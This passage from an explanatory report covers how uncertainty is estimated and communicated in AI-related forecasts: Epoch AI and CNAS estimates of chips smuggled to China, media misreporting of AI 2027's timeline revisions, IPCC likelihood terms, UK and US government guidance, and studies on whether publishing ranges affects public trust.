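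Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total for 2024 and 2025 together in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median is 660,000, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is almost five times the CNAS figure, mostly because the two estimates cover different periods and use different units.

| | CNAS | Epoch AI |
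|---|---|---|
| Headline median | 140,000 | 660,000 |
| Period | 2024 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Unit | chips | H100-equivalents |
| Chips in 2024, median | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2024, 90 percent interval | 17,000 to 772,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The diversion estimate starts from alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its median is 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the sellers. Its median is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

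The combined interval is narrower than either of these because the simulation averages a draw from one estimate with a draw from the other, so an extreme value from one is usually averaged with a moderate value from the other. If each draw used one of the two estimates, picked at random, the 90 percent interval would be roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million by a hand calculation. Averaging would be reasonable if the two estimates had independent errors, but five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the other chips may too. Epoch AI does tell readers that averaging narrowed the interval and raised the median.

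It also reports an easily missed correlation between parts of the year. The simulation divides 2025 into three periods because a temporary American ban on another type of chip increased smuggling in the middle of the year. All three periods share a random shock, since drawing them independently would have made the year's total look too certain.

The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that investigators detect. The true total is ten times what they have seen if they detect 10 percent of it, but only 1.25 times if they detect 80 percent. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent. A reader can settle this discrepancy only by checking the code. The main text also leaves out the number of draws and the exact weights of the two estimates. The weights matter more, since a simulation this simple can easily run enough draws.

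Both organisations' intervals are too wide to show whether export controls are working. At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, smuggling is a secondary source of computing power for China, and at the high end it exceeds all legal sources. CNAS sensibly concluded that the government should collect better data. In 2023, CNAS had proposed a registry of exported chips with random inspections. If 10,000 of a million registered chips were missing, 229 inspections would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The whole programme would cost about $11 million a year.

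### How AI 2027's scenario year became a forecast

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, is named for the year of its most dramatic events. When drafting began in early 2024, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2027, but by publication it was 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on a contributor's blog, Astral Codex Ten, mentioned this and said the date was kept because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2031.

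In forecasts of when an AI milestone will arrive, the most likely year, or mode, often comes well before the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2025 thinks that the wait for some milestone follows a log-normal distribution with a median of four years and a log-standard deviation of 0.8. The most likely year is 2027, with a probability of only 17 percent, while the median is the start of 2029 and the mean is the middle of 2030. A journalist who compared this forecaster's mode with the median would report a delay of about two years, though the forecast had not changed.

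Something similar happened after the group published its new model in December 2025. In a story headlined *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Guardian used nearly the same headline, and several other outlets covered the change.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists three kinds of error in articles about the group's forecasts. Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Some compared the year the group had previously considered most likely with the result of a single run of the new model at median parameters. Some attributed that run to Kokotajlo, although it used the website's default settings, which were Lifland's.

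Kokotajlo had become less sure that AI would arrive soon. His median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The articles correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later, but they gave the wrong starting point, and some misattributed the forecast. The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't prominently published its old medians or its new most likely year. It has since put the most likely year, the median and the run at median parameters in separate columns, with personal forecasts and model outputs in separate rows. It also added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings.

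A graph in the scenario caused a separate problem. Its curve of AI's growing time horizon, which reached the superhuman coder in early 2027, didn't come from the simulation. According to the caption, each doubling was 15 percent easier than the last, while the simulation used 10 percent, and the graph wasn't labeled with a forecaster or a set of parameters. Yet members of the team shared versions of it when new systems came out and presented each new data point that fell near the curve as weak evidence for the forecast. The first version also showed one system's time horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest systems.

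The physicist who criticised the timelines model pointed this out in June 2025. Lifland then plotted actual runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, compared them with the curve, and agreed that the curve didn't represent them well. The team apologised and promised to make later graphs match the model. Plotting actual runs from the start, with the forecaster and parameters in the caption, would have avoided the problem with little extra work.

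AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points on a forecast's distribution rather than only the year with a 50 percent chance. For a survey of AI researchers, its suggested summary is that full automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20 percent) by 2048 but will probably (80 percent) be feasible by 2103. A headline writer can still quote one of these dates, but can't easily present it as the year when the experts expect automation.

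### Official guidance on uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, separates two judgments that a single percentage mixes together. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. Confidence is how well founded the finding is, given the quality of the evidence and how far the experts agree. The 2010 guidance for IPCC authors gives each likelihood term a numerical range:

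| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

Confidence is rated in words, from very low to very high, without numbers. Tadepalli's result would be reported as "about as likely as not, low confidence", while a coin landing heads would be "about as likely as not, very high confidence". Decision-makers should treat the two differently if better evidence could arrive before they decide.

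Defined terms also make loose wording easier to spot. Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true total of smuggled compute is above 300,000 H100-equivalents. Its own interval implies a probability of about 94 percent, which is "very likely" on the IPCC scale but not "virtually certain".

The IPCC's 2013 report also allowed for errors in the climate models themselves. It described the range that contained 90 percent of the models' results for future warming as only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66 percent. An analyst of AI risk could do the same with a 90 percent interval from a single model. How far to lower the probability is a judgment, but lowering it is better than presenting the interval as if the model's equations were certainly right.

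The UK Treasury published the Aqua Book, its guidance on analysis for government, in 2015, following a review of the government's models after errors in the award of a rail franchise. The book gives separate responsibilities to the commissioner of an analysis, the analyst, and the person who checks that the work is good enough. Analysts should explain the uncertainty in their results, and commissioners should make sure they understand it before using the results. This division suits AI risk models because the person who built a model is badly placed to judge whether its structure is sound.

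The United States has the most specific requirement. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on the costs and benefits of regulations, calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's yearly economic effects reach $1 billion. The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the budget office to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 text. The circular covers federal regulations, not voluntary agreements with AI companies or companies' own risk reports.

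### Whether ranges cost trust

Officials sometimes leave out ranges for fear of losing public trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. A verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more. A larger international study by Kerr and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about numerical ranges.

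Another disadvantage of words without numbers is that people interpret them differently. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of IPCC sentences took the likelihood terms to be less extreme than their official definitions. Many readers took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90 percent. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought their interpretations closer to the official definitions.

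These results support publishing "68 to 81 percent" instead of "around 72 percent, though this is uncertain". They are less informative about the widest ranges in AI forecasting, such as 32 to 81 percent or 2027 to 2085. Such ranges might affect trust quite differently from an unemployment figure, which comes from an established statistical office and has a narrow margin of error.

Readers' reactions may depend more on the reason for the uncertainty than on its size. In a review of earlier experiments, Gustafson and Rice (2020) found that stating error ranges and probabilities generally had neutral or positive effects, whereas reporting that experts disagreed tended to have negative ones. Much of the uncertainty about AI is disagreement between experts, so reporting it could reduce trust somewhat.

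Admitting that the evidence is weak can also reduce trust. Schneider and colleagues (2021) showed Americans a graphic about eye protection against Covid and varied only what it said about the quality of the evidence. People told that the quality was low trusted the information less, while those told nothing about quality responded much like those told it was high. If people read AI forecasts the same way, an official who sees "49 percent" with no comment on the evidence will probably assume the evidence is good.
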